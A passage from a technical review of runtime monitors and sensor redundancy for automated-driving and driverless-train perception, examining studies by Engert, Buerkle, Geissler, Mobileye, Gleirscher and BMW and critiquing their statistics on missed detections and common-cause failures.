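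The condition on false alarms is strict because the monitor checks the scene so often. In the illustration, a car meets a pedestrian on a collision course once in 1,000 km, so the network misses one such person per million kilometres. Driving that far at an average of 50 km/h takes 20,000 hours, during which a monitor that checks the scene ten times a second makes 720 million checks. If one check in a million raised a false alarm, the car would react needlessly 720 times for each real miss, or about once every 1,400 km.

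Coverage is also hard to measure. If a monitor catches all of 29 independent misses, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of misses. But a network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 needs about 29,000 encounters to produce 29 misses. Testing the network and monitor together against the limit of one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a failure, so measuring coverage separately saves effort only if developers provoke misses artificially, for example with fog in a simulator. The coverage figure then applies to provoked misses, which may differ from those on the road.

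### Predicting the echoes of a car

Engert and colleagues built a check of this kind for the pre-crash network that Zaumseil and colleagues had trained. From a single radar frame, the network proposes a box for the car, with a centre, length, width and heading. The check treats the box as a hypothesis. It calculates which echoes a car in that position should give and compares them with the echoes the radar received:

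1. It divides the box into 10 cm squares and uses the outer three rows on each side, because radar waves penetrate about 30 cm into a car's body.
2. It works out from the angles which sides of the car face the radar.
3. It predicts the strength of the echo from each square. The strength depends on the distance and on the angle at which the wave meets the surface. Wheels count as stronger reflectors than the body.
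4. It predicts how many points each square should produce. For the body, the formula is 4.78/R at a distance of R metres, or about one point per square at 5 metres. Wheels produce extra points because of their micro-Doppler signatures.
5. It sorts the measured points into the same squares and scores how well they match the prediction.
6. It turns the box in steps of one degree, from 10 degrees one way to 10 degrees the other, and repeats the comparison each time. The heading with the best match replaces the network's heading.

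The score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For points sorted into bins of width d along one edge of the car, the Wasserstein distance is d × Σ|Pₖ − Qₖ|, where Pₖ and Qₖ are the shares of measured and predicted points in the first k bins, and the sum runs over all bins.

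Suppose the model predicts half the points in bin 1 and half in bin 2, but the radar finds them in bins 2 and 3. Each bin is 10 cm wide and the whole pattern has shifted by one bin, so the Wasserstein distance is 10 cm. A shift of five bins would give 50 cm. Comparing the patterns bin by bin would score a shift of two bins the same as a shift of five, since the patterns don't overlap in either case.

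Engert and colleagues calculate this distance for the position of the points, their number and their strength. They average each distance over the four sides and three rows, then rescale it so that the best of the 21 headings gets 0 and the worst gets 1. They add the three values and choose the heading with the lowest score. In one sample frame, the network's heading scored about 1.7, and turning it by 6 degrees gave the lowest score. The score also had a smaller dip near 1 degree, where a search that stopped at the first improvement could have ended.

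The model uses speeds only to predict how many points a turning wheel produces. The score does not compare speeds, so the check would not detect a box whose echoes move at the wrong speed for a car.

### Heading errors in 1,192 frames

At 20 km/h, the speed of the test car, an error of 5 degrees in the heading moves the car's predicted position by half a metre to one side after one second. Engert and colleagues compared the network's headings with and without the check:

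| Heading error | Network alone | Network with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 3.50° | 2.84° |
| Median size | 2.24° | 1.84° |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 5.27° | 4.24° |
| Size that 95% of frames stay below | 11.16° | 9.37° |
| Frames wrong by less than 2° | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| Frames wrong by 5° or more | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| Average tendency to one side | −0.36° | +0.68° |

Engert and colleagues' check reduced the number of frames with a large error by a third, from about 283 to about 190. It works without retraining the network or looking inside it, so a supplier could add it to a finished product. An engineer can also read each step of the check and see why it preferred a certain heading, which is rarely possible with the network.

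The check is itself quite inaccurate, however. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true headings of 7,324 other frames, it turned the box by 3.35 degrees on average, though a perfect check would not have turned it at all. This average turn is close to the network's average error of 3.50 degrees on the test frames. The check still helps overall because it reduces the network's largest errors, but it will also make some good headings worse, and the study does not report how many. It also cannot fully correct the largest errors, because the search stops at 10 degrees and the network's heading was wrong by more than 11 degrees in 5% of the frames.

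The tests again used only one car and a stationary radar, and the radar's maximum range in the indoor hall was 25 metres. On the road the radar moves too, and the check would have to work for vans, lorries and cars with other wheels. Engert and colleagues set the reflectivity of the wheels and body, and two further constants, using the same 7,324 frames that trained the network. The test frames were new but showed the same car, so the results don't show whether these settings suit another one.

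Anyone reproducing the model would first need an explanation of the constant in its formula for the number of points, published as 4.78/R. The formula uses the radar's angular resolution, but the only angular figure in the study is an accuracy of 0.12 degrees, which would give 48/R, ten times as much. The published constant corresponds to a resolution of 1.2 degrees. The difference changes how heavily the model weights the wheels relative to the body.

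Zaumseil and colleagues listed 3,242 test frames for their research radar and 1,192 for the production radars. Engert and colleagues describe the research radar, but their test set has 1,192 frames, and their 7,324 training frames match neither of Zaumseil's training sets. An assessor would have to ask which recordings they used, because the research radar delivered about 80 times as many points per frame as the production radars.

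Engert and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸ for the improvement, but their Wilcoxon signed-rank test treats every frame as independent. Each drive produced about 120 frames in quick succession, and a heading that is wrong in one frame is likely to be wrong in the next for the same reason. The 1,192 frames therefore amount to about ten independent samples, one per drive. If each drive were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, the probability that all ten improved would be one in 1,024, and the probability that at least eight improved would be about 5%. The published figures combine all the frames, so readers can't tell how many drives improved.

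The network and the check are both weakest when a car approaches head-on, because the radar then sees only one side of it. Zaumseil and colleagues measured the network's largest heading errors in these approaches, 9.5 degrees for cars closer than 5 metres, compared with 2.6 degrees between 5 and 12 metres. Engert and colleagues acknowledge that the check also has less information in that case.

### Missed cars and ghosts

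Engert and colleagues did not test whether the check reduces missed cars or false detections. Like SMIRK's check for unfamiliar inputs, it could not find a missed car, because it starts from a box the network has drawn. In the close-range frames where the original network missed the car, the check would have had no box to turn and would have raised no alarm.

Two steps in the calculation prevent the check from rejecting a box that the network has drawn around a ghost, which it might otherwise do. The calculation first scales the predicted and measured points to the same total before comparing them, so a ghost with a tenth of the expected echoes can match as well as a real car. It then rescales the scores within each frame, so one of the 21 headings always comes out best, even if they all match poorly. The experiment tested only corrections to the heading of a real object, although Engert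 and colleagues describe the method as a way to identify physically implausible objects.

To reject ghosts, developers would need a score that they can compare between frames, and a limit on that score tested on both ghosts and real cars. They could also use the model to look for echoes that no box explains. Points outside any box that show the speed pattern of a turning wheel would be good evidence of a missed car. Pedestrians would need a separate model because they have no wheels. Even that model could not find the woman if the lorry's echo has pushed hers below the detection threshold, because the radar would report no points from her.

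### Fixed rules around a radar network

*Harmonizing Generative AI and ISO 26262 for Safe and Intelligent ADAS Systems* (Jain, 2026) uses fixed rules instead of a physical model to supervise a radar network for advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS). According to the abstract, Jain compared a conventional radar pipeline with one that includes a neural network, using a simulated radar in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In poor conditions, the pipeline with the network had better recall (it missed fewer objects) and a better F1 score, but it produced moderately more false detections. The abstract gives no figures for these results and limits the findings to simulation.

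The F1 score combines recall and precision as 2T/(2T + F + M), where T is the number of correct detections, F the number of false ones and M the number of misses. It can rise even when false alarms increase. In a made-up example with 100 pedestrians, a conventional detector finds 60 and reports 10 who are not there, for an F1 score of 0.71. A network finds 75 and reports 20 who are not there, for a score of 0.77, but this doubles the number of false detections that could make the car brake unnecessarily. Jain's result is good news for missed detections only if the supervision can handle the extra false ones.

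Jain's abstract names confidence gating and deterministic supervision as ways to limit the network. Confidence gating discards every detection whose confidence is below a threshold. Like SMIRK's check for unfamiliar inputs, it reduces false alarms but can only add to the misses, so the better recall probably comes from the network. According to the abstract, Jain compared a pipeline with a network to one without. To measure what the supervision contributes, Jain would also have to compare the same network with and without the rules.

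### Looking for missing objects with another sensor

In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues concede that a monitor simpler than the system it watches can detect only some of that system's errors. They also write that checking for missed and false objects requires a redundant sensor. Their monitor, developed at Intel Labs, uses a lidar.

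The monitor, which uses no neural network, divides the surroundings into a grid and uses the lidar points to estimate the probability that each cell contains an obstacle. It then compares the grid with the object list. An occupied cell that no listed object covers indicates a missed object, and a listed object that covers no occupied cells indicates a false one. If the list left out the woman beside the lorry but the lidar detected her, the monitor would find occupied cells that no listed object explains. However, it enlarges each object's outline to allow for measurement errors, so the lorry's outline could cover a person standing very close to it, and the monitor would not notice that she was missing from the list.

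A separate part of the monitor checks whether each object moves in a physically possible way. It uses the last reported position, speed and heading to predict the next position, and raises an alarm if the object is somewhere else or would have had to accelerate or turn too sharply. Buerkle and colleagues had studied missed objects in earlier work, so here they tested errors in position and speed. They took perfect object lists, mostly from CARLA, and added errors of different sizes:

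| Error | Size the monitor detected reliably | Size Buerkle and colleagues consider dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting position error, 0.5 m cells | 0.7 m | about 1 m |
| Lasting position error, 0.2 m cells | 0.4 m | about 1 m |
| Brief speed error | 2 m/s | about 3 m/s |
| Lasting speed error | 6 m/s | about 3 m/s |

The bottom row shows that lasting errors are harder to detect than brief ones. A sudden jump in speed implies an impossible acceleration, but a speed that is always wrong by the same amount does not. The motion check could not detect lasting position errors, because an object that is always reported a metre too far away still moves plausibly. Only the comparison with the lidar found them, and in the busier simulated scene and on real recordings it found only about 90% of them, because other objects sometimes hid the object being checked.

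These results support a simple monitor more strongly than the radar studies do, because the monitor has its own evidence and each check took under 20 milliseconds on a modest processor. The false alarms still need work. Buerkle and colleagues call the motion check's rate negligible because it stayed below 0.5%. If that rate applies to each object at each update, a car that tracks 30 objects ten times a second could still receive up to 1.5 false alarms a second. The car would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting, which would delay braking. The study covers only detection, not how the car should respond.

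### Comparing sensors along a road

*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) applied plausibility checks to several sensors at once. It simulated roadside sensors, including 12 radars along 600 metres of motorway, that send object lists to passing automated vehicles. The radars' fields of view overlap, so neighbouring radars should report the same vehicles.

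For each reported object, the method checks whether it lies within the sensor's view, whether another object should be hiding it, whether it is on the road and whether its size and speed are possible. For instance, an object less than two metres long and wide but faster than 20 metres per second is implausible. The method then compares the sensors. If one radar reports a car and a neighbouring radar has a clear view of the same spot but reports nothing, the method records a miss for the neighbour. From these results it calculates what share of the evidence supports the object's existence, what share contradicts it and what share is inconclusive. The probability that the object exists is the supporting share plus half the inconclusive share.

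Geissler and colleagues then introduced faults. When they turned one radar a few degrees out of position, its misses increased and the probability of existence fell for nearby vehicles. When they made one radar accept objects too readily, it reported vehicles that were not there, and neighbouring radars recorded more misses because they could not confirm those vehicles. An engineer who looked only at the misses would have suspected the wrong radars. At a simulated city junction, the researchers blocked part of a lidar's view to imitate a splash of mud. The fault became visible in the statistics once the blocked area was large enough.

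Dirt on a sensor is one of the failures that none of the tests of radar networks covered, so this method is a useful addition. But it looks for a persistent fault over many objects, in five-second intervals, and an encounter with a pedestrian may be over in four seconds. It could warn that a sensor has become unreliable, but it could not make the car brake for one missed pedestrian. It also assumes that only one sensor is faulty at a time, which would not hold in a snowstorm that covers them all.

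Geissler and colleagues treated their evidence more carefully than Engert and colleagues did. Because an object with a low score at one moment will probably have a low score at the next, they averaged each five-second interval and counted it as one observation. This gave them 74 observations from the 370 seconds at the junction, instead of several thousand.

### FAME and the claim of a path to certification

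*Taming Silent Failures* promises engineers a "practical, certifiable pathway" for using AI in safety-critical systems. Its framework, called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), lets engineers write safety rules as formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on signals over time. One of the examples is:

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F means "at some point within the interval". The formula requires that whenever an object is less than 30 metres away and labelled "pedestrian", its confidence score rises above 0.8 within a tenth of a second. A tool turns the formula into monitoring code, which in the experiment used less than 0.1% of the detection network's computing time. An assessor could read the rule, test whether the code implements it correctly and trace it to a safety goal, which suits ISO 26262 well.

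The experiment used a camera network, YOLOv4, in the CARLA driving simulator, so it provides no evidence about radar. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to have a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times and the monitor detected 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. *Taming Silent Failures* calculates that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs.

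The formula applies only to objects that the network has labelled as pedestrians. If the network never reports the woman, no object meets the condition, and the rule counts as satisfied. In one run, low sun blinded the camera and the network lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm, but only because the network had detected that person before. The network may have no earlier detection of a pedestrian who steps out from behind a lorry.

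In both failures that the monitor missed, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. *Taming Silent Failures* defines a silent failure as a confident output that is wrong, so these two cases fit the definition best, but its rule checks for low confidence. The paper proposes another rule, that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". The simulator records which objects are truly pedestrians, but a monitor in a car would need another source of information to evaluate this rule.

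The 93.5% figure also depends on the experiment's definition of a failure, which covers only runs in which the network broke the confidence rule. A run could still have counted as a success if the network had placed a pedestrian two metres to one side or reported the wrong walking direction. The percentage measures how well the monitor enforces its own rule in the simulated scenes, and is weak evidence of the share of dangerous errors it would catch on the road.

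*Taming Silent Failures* nevertheless uses the result to argue for certification. It proposes that the monitor provide the diagnostic coverage ISO 26262 requires of a safety mechanism, in addition to the ASIL decomposition, which would still require the network to meet ASIL B. But the coverage figures in ISO 26262 concern random hardware faults, for which it ranks 90% as medium and 99% as high. Engineers can list the ways a memory chip fails and estimate how often each occurs, but they have no such list for a pedestrian detector, so the result of 29 out of 31 simulated failures cannot replace a hardware coverage figure. The proposal cites no assessment by a certifier.

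*Taming Silent Failures* acknowledges that FAME depends on the quality of its rules and cannot protect against situations that no rule covers. The objection about unknown failure modes then applies to the rules instead of the network's training data. FAME's developers try to extend the rules by simulating sensor faults and bad weather and by adding a rule after each dangerous error the monitor misses. For the woman beside the lorry, they would need a rule that compares the object list with a signal that still contains her and raises an alarm when she is absent from the list.

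## Redundant sensors and the amount of testing needed

Some companies go beyond a runtime monitor and build two complete perception systems into the car, so that one can detect what the other misses. They argue that nobody can drive far enough to prove a single system safe, but a company can test two weaker systems separately and multiply their failure probabilities.

### Why proof by driving takes so long

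If a system fails dangerously λ times per hour on average, the chance that a test fleet drives T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). That chance drops to 5% when λT reaches 3.0, so after T failure-free hours the carmaker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/T. To show at most one failure in 10 million hours, it needs 30 million hours without a failure, which would take a thousand test cars driving ten hours a day more than eight years. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

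The calculation assumes that the test roads resemble the customers' roads and that the system stays the same. If the developers retrain the network or otherwise materially change it, they have to start the test again, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. For perception, they can replay recorded sensor data through the new network instead of driving again. They still need 30 million hours of recordings in which they know where the objects were, and the recordings lose their value as a test once the developers use them to correct the network. Replay doesn't work for the software that plans the car's movements, because a different manoeuvre would have changed how other drivers reacted.

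In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of Mobileye, put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at one per million hours of driving and argue that society will expect machines to have a rate a thousand times lower. They conclude that demonstrating this would take a billion hours of test driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and that the testing would have to be repeated after a change to even one line of the planning code. A billion hours would not be enough for 95% confidence, because a car that causes one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of completing that test without one. The test would have to last about three billion hours with no fatal accident.

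In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) use German accident figures to work out the cost of a direct test. They estimate that an average driver causes one death in at least 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, the automated car has to be ten times safer, and perception may account for half of the remaining risk. The test then takes 15 billion kilometres. Labelling the objects in even one image every ten metres would mean 1.5 trillion images and cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the amount of data about a hundredfold.

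### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Its production design combines the two systems, each of which has to detect every relevant object and build its own complete model of the surroundings. The more common design, low-level fusion, first merges the signals of all sensors and then builds one model from them.

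According to Mobileye's web page *True Redundancy*, a fused system needs "hundreds of millions of hours" of data for every software update, whereas tens of thousands of hours are enough to show that a separate channel is accurate enough. Mobileye also says the car can keep driving safely if one channel fails. On its safety methodology page, the company explains that separate channels need less data because the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities that each subsystem misses it, so it can test each subsystem against a much lower standard.

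To meet a target of one failure in 100 million hours, two independent channels each need to reach only one failure in 10,000 hours, because 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million. By the 3/T rule, showing this takes 30,000 failure-free hours per channel. The same calculation is consistent with a 2017 claim by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that about 100,000 hours of recorded data could support their target of one failure in a billion hours.

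*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), published by Intel, Mobileye's owner at the time, applies the argument to a target of one failure in 10 million hours. Weast assumes that the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel each fail once in 10,000 hours, and multiplies to get one failure in 100 million hours, ten times better than the target. A hundred test cars could provide the evidence in a few months. Two errors make the result look more impressive than it is. Weast puts human drivers at one injury accident in 50,000 hours, so the combined system would be 2,000 times better, not 10,000 times as Weast states. Weast also converts 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour to 30 billion miles, but the correct figure is 300 million.

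Weast counts only failures that could lead to a crash. Missing an object 50 metres off the road, for example, would not change how the car drives. Weast decides which failures matter using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's set of formulas for safe distances and right of way. Salay and colleagues similarly excluded misses of cars outside the lane. Excluding harmless errors lowers the number of failures that each channel has to avoid.

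Even if the channels are fully independent, multiplying their failures per hour, as Weast does, can give the wrong failure rate for the system, because a channel can miss a pedestrian only when there is one to detect. In the earlier illustration, a car met a pedestrian on a collision course once in 1,000 km, or once in 20 hours at 50 km/h. If a channel makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, always in such an encounter, it misses one pedestrian in 500. Two such channels both miss one pedestrian in 250,000, or one in 5 million hours, which falls short of the target of 10 million hours. If dangerous encounters came ten times an hour instead, the same two channels would fail together only once in a billion hours. A test plan therefore has to count encounters, separately for each dangerous situation.

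Multiplying also assumes that the car brakes even if only one channel reports an object. The car then brakes for either channel's false detections, so if each channel falsely detects an obstacle once in 5,000 hours, the car stops needlessly every 2,500 hours. Weast regards this as a comfort issue if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. SMIRK's developers considered needless braking their main hazard because many drivers follow too closely.

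### When both channels miss the same object

Suppose each of two channels misses one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object once in a million. But if 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that also defeats the other channel, those shared misses alone come to 10 in a million. The remaining misses coincide by chance about once in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the rate if all misses were independent.

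Reliability engineers have long used this calculation for duplicated pumps and valves and call it the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction. The table also covers channels that are ten times better:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss, if each channel misses 1 in 1,000 | Both miss, if each channel misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
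| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 0.1 in a million |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 101 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 60% | 600 in a million | 60 in a million |

If the two channels have no shared causes of misses, cutting both miss rates tenfold cuts the system's miss rate a hundredfold. If 1% or more of each channel's misses are shared, the same improvement cuts the system's miss rate only about tenfold, because the shared misses dominate. A supplier that improves its channels without reducing the shared causes will therefore gain less than it would if the channels failed independently.

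With Weast's figures, if the two channels share 1% of their failures, they fail together once in a million hours instead of once in 100 million. To meet the target of 10 million hours, they can share at most about one failure in 1,000.

Mobileye writes that dividing the subsystems by type of sensor "increases" their independence. That is reasonable, but the product rule in the same sentence holds only if they are completely independent. The 2017 paper is more careful and assumes that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as they would if they were independent. A modest c weakens the argument only a little. In the example with a shared fraction of 1%, c is 11. If both channels miss a tenth as often but still share 1% of their misses, c rises to 101. A value of c measured on a weak prototype therefore can't be carried over to a better product.

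One common cause is a lorry that completely hides the woman from the camera, the lidar and usually the radar, so comparing the sensors will not reveal her. Here Weast relies on a driving rule that requires the car to be cautious where its view is limited and to assume that a pedestrian may come out from behind a vehicle. Another common cause is shared labels, from which two networks can learn the same mistake, as in the hypothetical lane-keeping example from exida's engineers.

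*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of camera, lidar and radar faults, adds causes of shared failure that come from the car itself. Sensor failures are reasonably independent when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring distances. That independence can break down when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines them, or when the car has wrong values for where its sensors point. Wrong pointing values make objects appear in the wrong place although each sensor seems healthy, and giving less weight to a doubtful sensor does not correct the offset.

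### Testing for shared misses

A company could try to measure the fraction of the first channel's failures that the second channel shares. To show with 95% confidence that this fraction is at most one in 1,000, the company needs to observe 3,000 failures of the first channel in which the second worked every time. If the first channel fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting those failures takes 30 million hours of driving, as much as the direct proof that the redundancy was meant to replace.

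Developers can shorten the testing by provoking failures. They can spray water at the camera, park dummies beside lorries or drive through artificial fog, and record whether the other channel still detects the object. The results apply only to the causes the developers thought of. Comparing the channels on customers' cars is also cheap, but it reveals an error only when the channels disagree, and the testing needs to find cases where they fail together. If both miss a pedestrian, nothing in the data marks the event unless the car has a near miss or someone checks the recording.

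Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often neural networks make the same mistakes on small academic image collections: handwritten characters, photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries, and handwritten digits stored as three-dimensional shapes. They varied the training data, network design and starting weights. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.60, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the networks always fail together.

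If two channels each miss a share p of the objects, and their misses have a correlation r, the share missed by both is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at one in 1,000 and r at 0.60, both channels miss the same 600 objects in a million, as in the bottom row of the table. A correlation of only 0.01 gives the 11 in a million.

The researchers then tried to make the networks independent by retraining committees of up to five and penalising them for making the same errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. In another experiment, they imitated different sensors by giving each network a flat projection of the three-dimensional digit from a different direction. This reduced the correlation more efficiently than the other methods, but not enough to save as much test data as independent channels would.

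For two independent channels in their most favourable case, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a carmaker needs about 29,000 times less data than for a direct test. Each channel must meet a confidence level of 97.5% for the pair to reach 95%, which takes about 260,000 km per channel, compared with 15 billion km for a direct test. This saving gives carmakers a strong incentive to assume independence.

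The figure of 0.60 comes from networks that were given the same picture or views of the same digit, so it does not apply to a camera and a radar. A radar measures speed and reflected power and a camera measures light, so the two should share fewer errors. The experiments still show that separate training data and different designs, the usual arguments for independence, can leave most of the correlation in place. For car sensors, the relevant measurement would be the number of objects on real roads that the camera channel and the radar-lidar channel both missed, divided by the number that each missed. Mobileye's two pages do not report it, and TÜV SÜD's review of the company's safety management did not cover it.

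Other researchers look for redundancy inside a single network. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate encoder, the part of a network that processes a sensor's data, for each sensor, with all the encoders feeding one shared representation. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder should still supply usable information. Kirchner and colleagues compare this to the redundant subsystems of ISO 26262. But their design first projects the lidar points onto the camera image, so a calibration error misaligns the two. A single later network then interprets everything, and an error there would affect both sensors' data. They ran no tests and leave proving the independence of the encoders to future work. In Mobileye's terms this is a fused system, and the carmaker would have to test it as one.

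### A railway comparison

Railway engineers face a simpler version of the same problem. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) examines freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board and must detect obstacles on the track with cameras. The paper's safety target is at most one missed obstacle per 10 million hours, the limit for Safety Integrity Level 3 on the railways' own scale.

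From published failure rates, they assume that an image classifier misses 4% of obstacles, and that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. A single channel would then miss an obstacle about once in 300 hours, which is 33,000 times too often. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that one learned channel cannot reach the required level, and they propose a module with two:

- One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing without any learning. Two networks with different training would be a second choice.
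- The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and signals an error if they disagree for some time.
- The channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring.

If the channels are independent, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of obstacles. At two obstacles a day, this is about one miss in 7,500 hours, still more than 1,000 times the limit. (The paper gives half this rate, which does not match its own factors.) Gleirscher and colleagues therefore combine three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. It fails to brake only if all six channels miss the obstacle. The calculated rate falls to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times lower than the limit, so they consider the function certifiable today, even with cameras alone.

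The margin of 300 disappears if the modules share even a few errors. If 1% of the obstacles that one module misses are also missed by both of the others, the rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the limit. The system meets the limit only if the shared fraction stays below about 0.075%. Six cameras could well miss the same obstacle if it has little contrast against the track bed.

Gleirscher and colleagues address common causes of failure. They expect a camera to recognise fog, snow or a sandstorm because the images lack clear shapes, and the train then makes an emergency stop. For the remaining cases, they propose a statistical test of independence. A program marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, and a standard test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. This can reveal that two channels use an image in the same way, but channels that rely on different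 pixels can still both overlook a grey boulder at dusk. Counting the obstacles that both channels miss would be a more direct test, but it requires many misses.

They also point out that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so certifiers could not approve a learned channel under the existing railway standards alone. They would add ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. The Bremen team's extended report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), keeps the conclusion for freight and metro trains but rules out driverless high-speed passenger trains for now. Nobody has published reliable failure rates for obstacle detection above 120 km/h.

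Unlike a car, a train can make an emergency stop whenever the modules disagree, and the signalling system keeps other trains away from it. The analysis covers only missed obstacles, not how often six channels would stop the train unnecessarily.

### BMW's safety integrity framework

Carmakers can use voting among sensors to limit both misses and needless stops. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. According to the paper, the framework supported the system's development, release and regulatory approval. The numbers in its examples are simplified for teaching, so they illustrate BMW's reasoning but don't measure how safe its car is.

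In the opening example, a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. A single sensor's error can then neither prevent the braking nor cause it. Testers record 1,000 encounters, in which the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the errors are independent, at least two sensors miss the pedestrian with a probability of

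p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

To get the same estimate from the finished system alone, the testers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. Testing the sensors separately reduces the amount of testing by a factor of 100. The formula adds one miss to those observed, so that a sensor with no observed misses does not get a rate of zero. It gives an average estimate, which is less cautious than the 95% bound from the 3/T rule. For the sensor without a miss, the estimate is 0.1% and the bound is 0.3%.

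The full method has six steps:

1. Set the acceptable risk. The system has to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do in the same conditions. In the example, people have 150 severe or fatal accidents in a billion hours of motorway jams, so the limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.
2. List the dangerous scenarios and give each a share of the risk. A car stranded halfway into the lane might occur once in 50 hours. If one such collision in ten is fatal and the scenario may cause one death in a billion hours, the car may fail to react in only one case in 2 million.
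3. Design the redundant system and define what is uncertain about each part, such as the distance at which each sensor detects the stranded car.
4. Measure these quantities, using customers' cars to learn how often a scenario occurs and track tests to learn how the sensors perform in it.
5. Simulate many random encounters with the measured distributions and calculate how often someone gets hurt.
6. Find out which factors contribute most to the risk, change the design and repeat.

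In step 5 of the example, 100,000 simulated encounters with the stranded car give a risk of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 per 100,000 encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, this scenario alone exceeds the limit for all scenarios together by a factor of seven. Step 6 traces most of the risk to the car's own speed, because at higher speeds the sensors report the stranded car later and the braking distance grows. More accurate braking control would hardly help, so the engineers instead limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, a solution they would not have reached by testing the sensors alone.

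Werling and colleagues treat shared causes of failure more thoroughly than the arguments that simply multiply the sensors' failure rates. They point out that radar and lidar can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background. If both miss the object, a car that requires two of three sensors to agree would not brake, even if the camera detected it clearly. Mobileye's design puts radar and lidar in the same channel, so a weakness they share does not affect the camera channel. However, if either channel can trigger braking alone, the car will brake needlessly more often.

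The framework includes such effects through a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each. For example, rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so treating the two effects separately would understate the risk. The engineers measure how each sensor performs in a given scenario, so the scenario's difficulty is not a hidden common cause.

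Developers use planned track tests to look for further influences. In one simulated example, a team varies four factors, including the car's speed and the angle of a stranded vehicle. Changing one factor at a time takes 100 runs and suggests that the angle does not matter. Testing all 16 combinations six times each takes 96 runs and shows that the angle does matter, partly in combination with the speed. Developers who test their triggering conditions one by one can overlook such a combination.

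Werling and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how strongly failures depend on one another when failures are rare. In the pedestrian example, if 1% of the second sensor's misses also affected the third, the chance that the car fails to brake would almost triple, from 1.1 to about 3 in 100,000. The testers would expect to see such a shared miss once in 50,000 encounters, but they recorded only 1,000 encounters. BMW reduces the problem by restricting the function to traffic jams at low speed. The paper's example of such a product also hands over to the driver in rain, which removes one important common cause of sensor failures from the operational design domain.

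Redundancy does not lower the development effort for each channel either. ASIL decomposition allows lower levels only if each element meets the original safety requirement on its own. Werling and colleagues argue that a perception channel known to miss some pedestrians cannot do this. They therefore develop every channel to the original level, even though the vote protects the car from a programming error in any one of them.

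### A missing step in the standards

Werling and colleagues criticise the standards for leaving out the calculation that their own framework provides. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the vehicle's acceptable risk has already been divided, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, into performance requirements for the AI component, such as a maximum miss rate. But apart from random hardware failures, ISO 26262 has no way of accepting occasional failures in a component that contains no fault. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down the vehicle's risk for Level 3 and above, but according to the paper it "stays vague on how to accomplish that".

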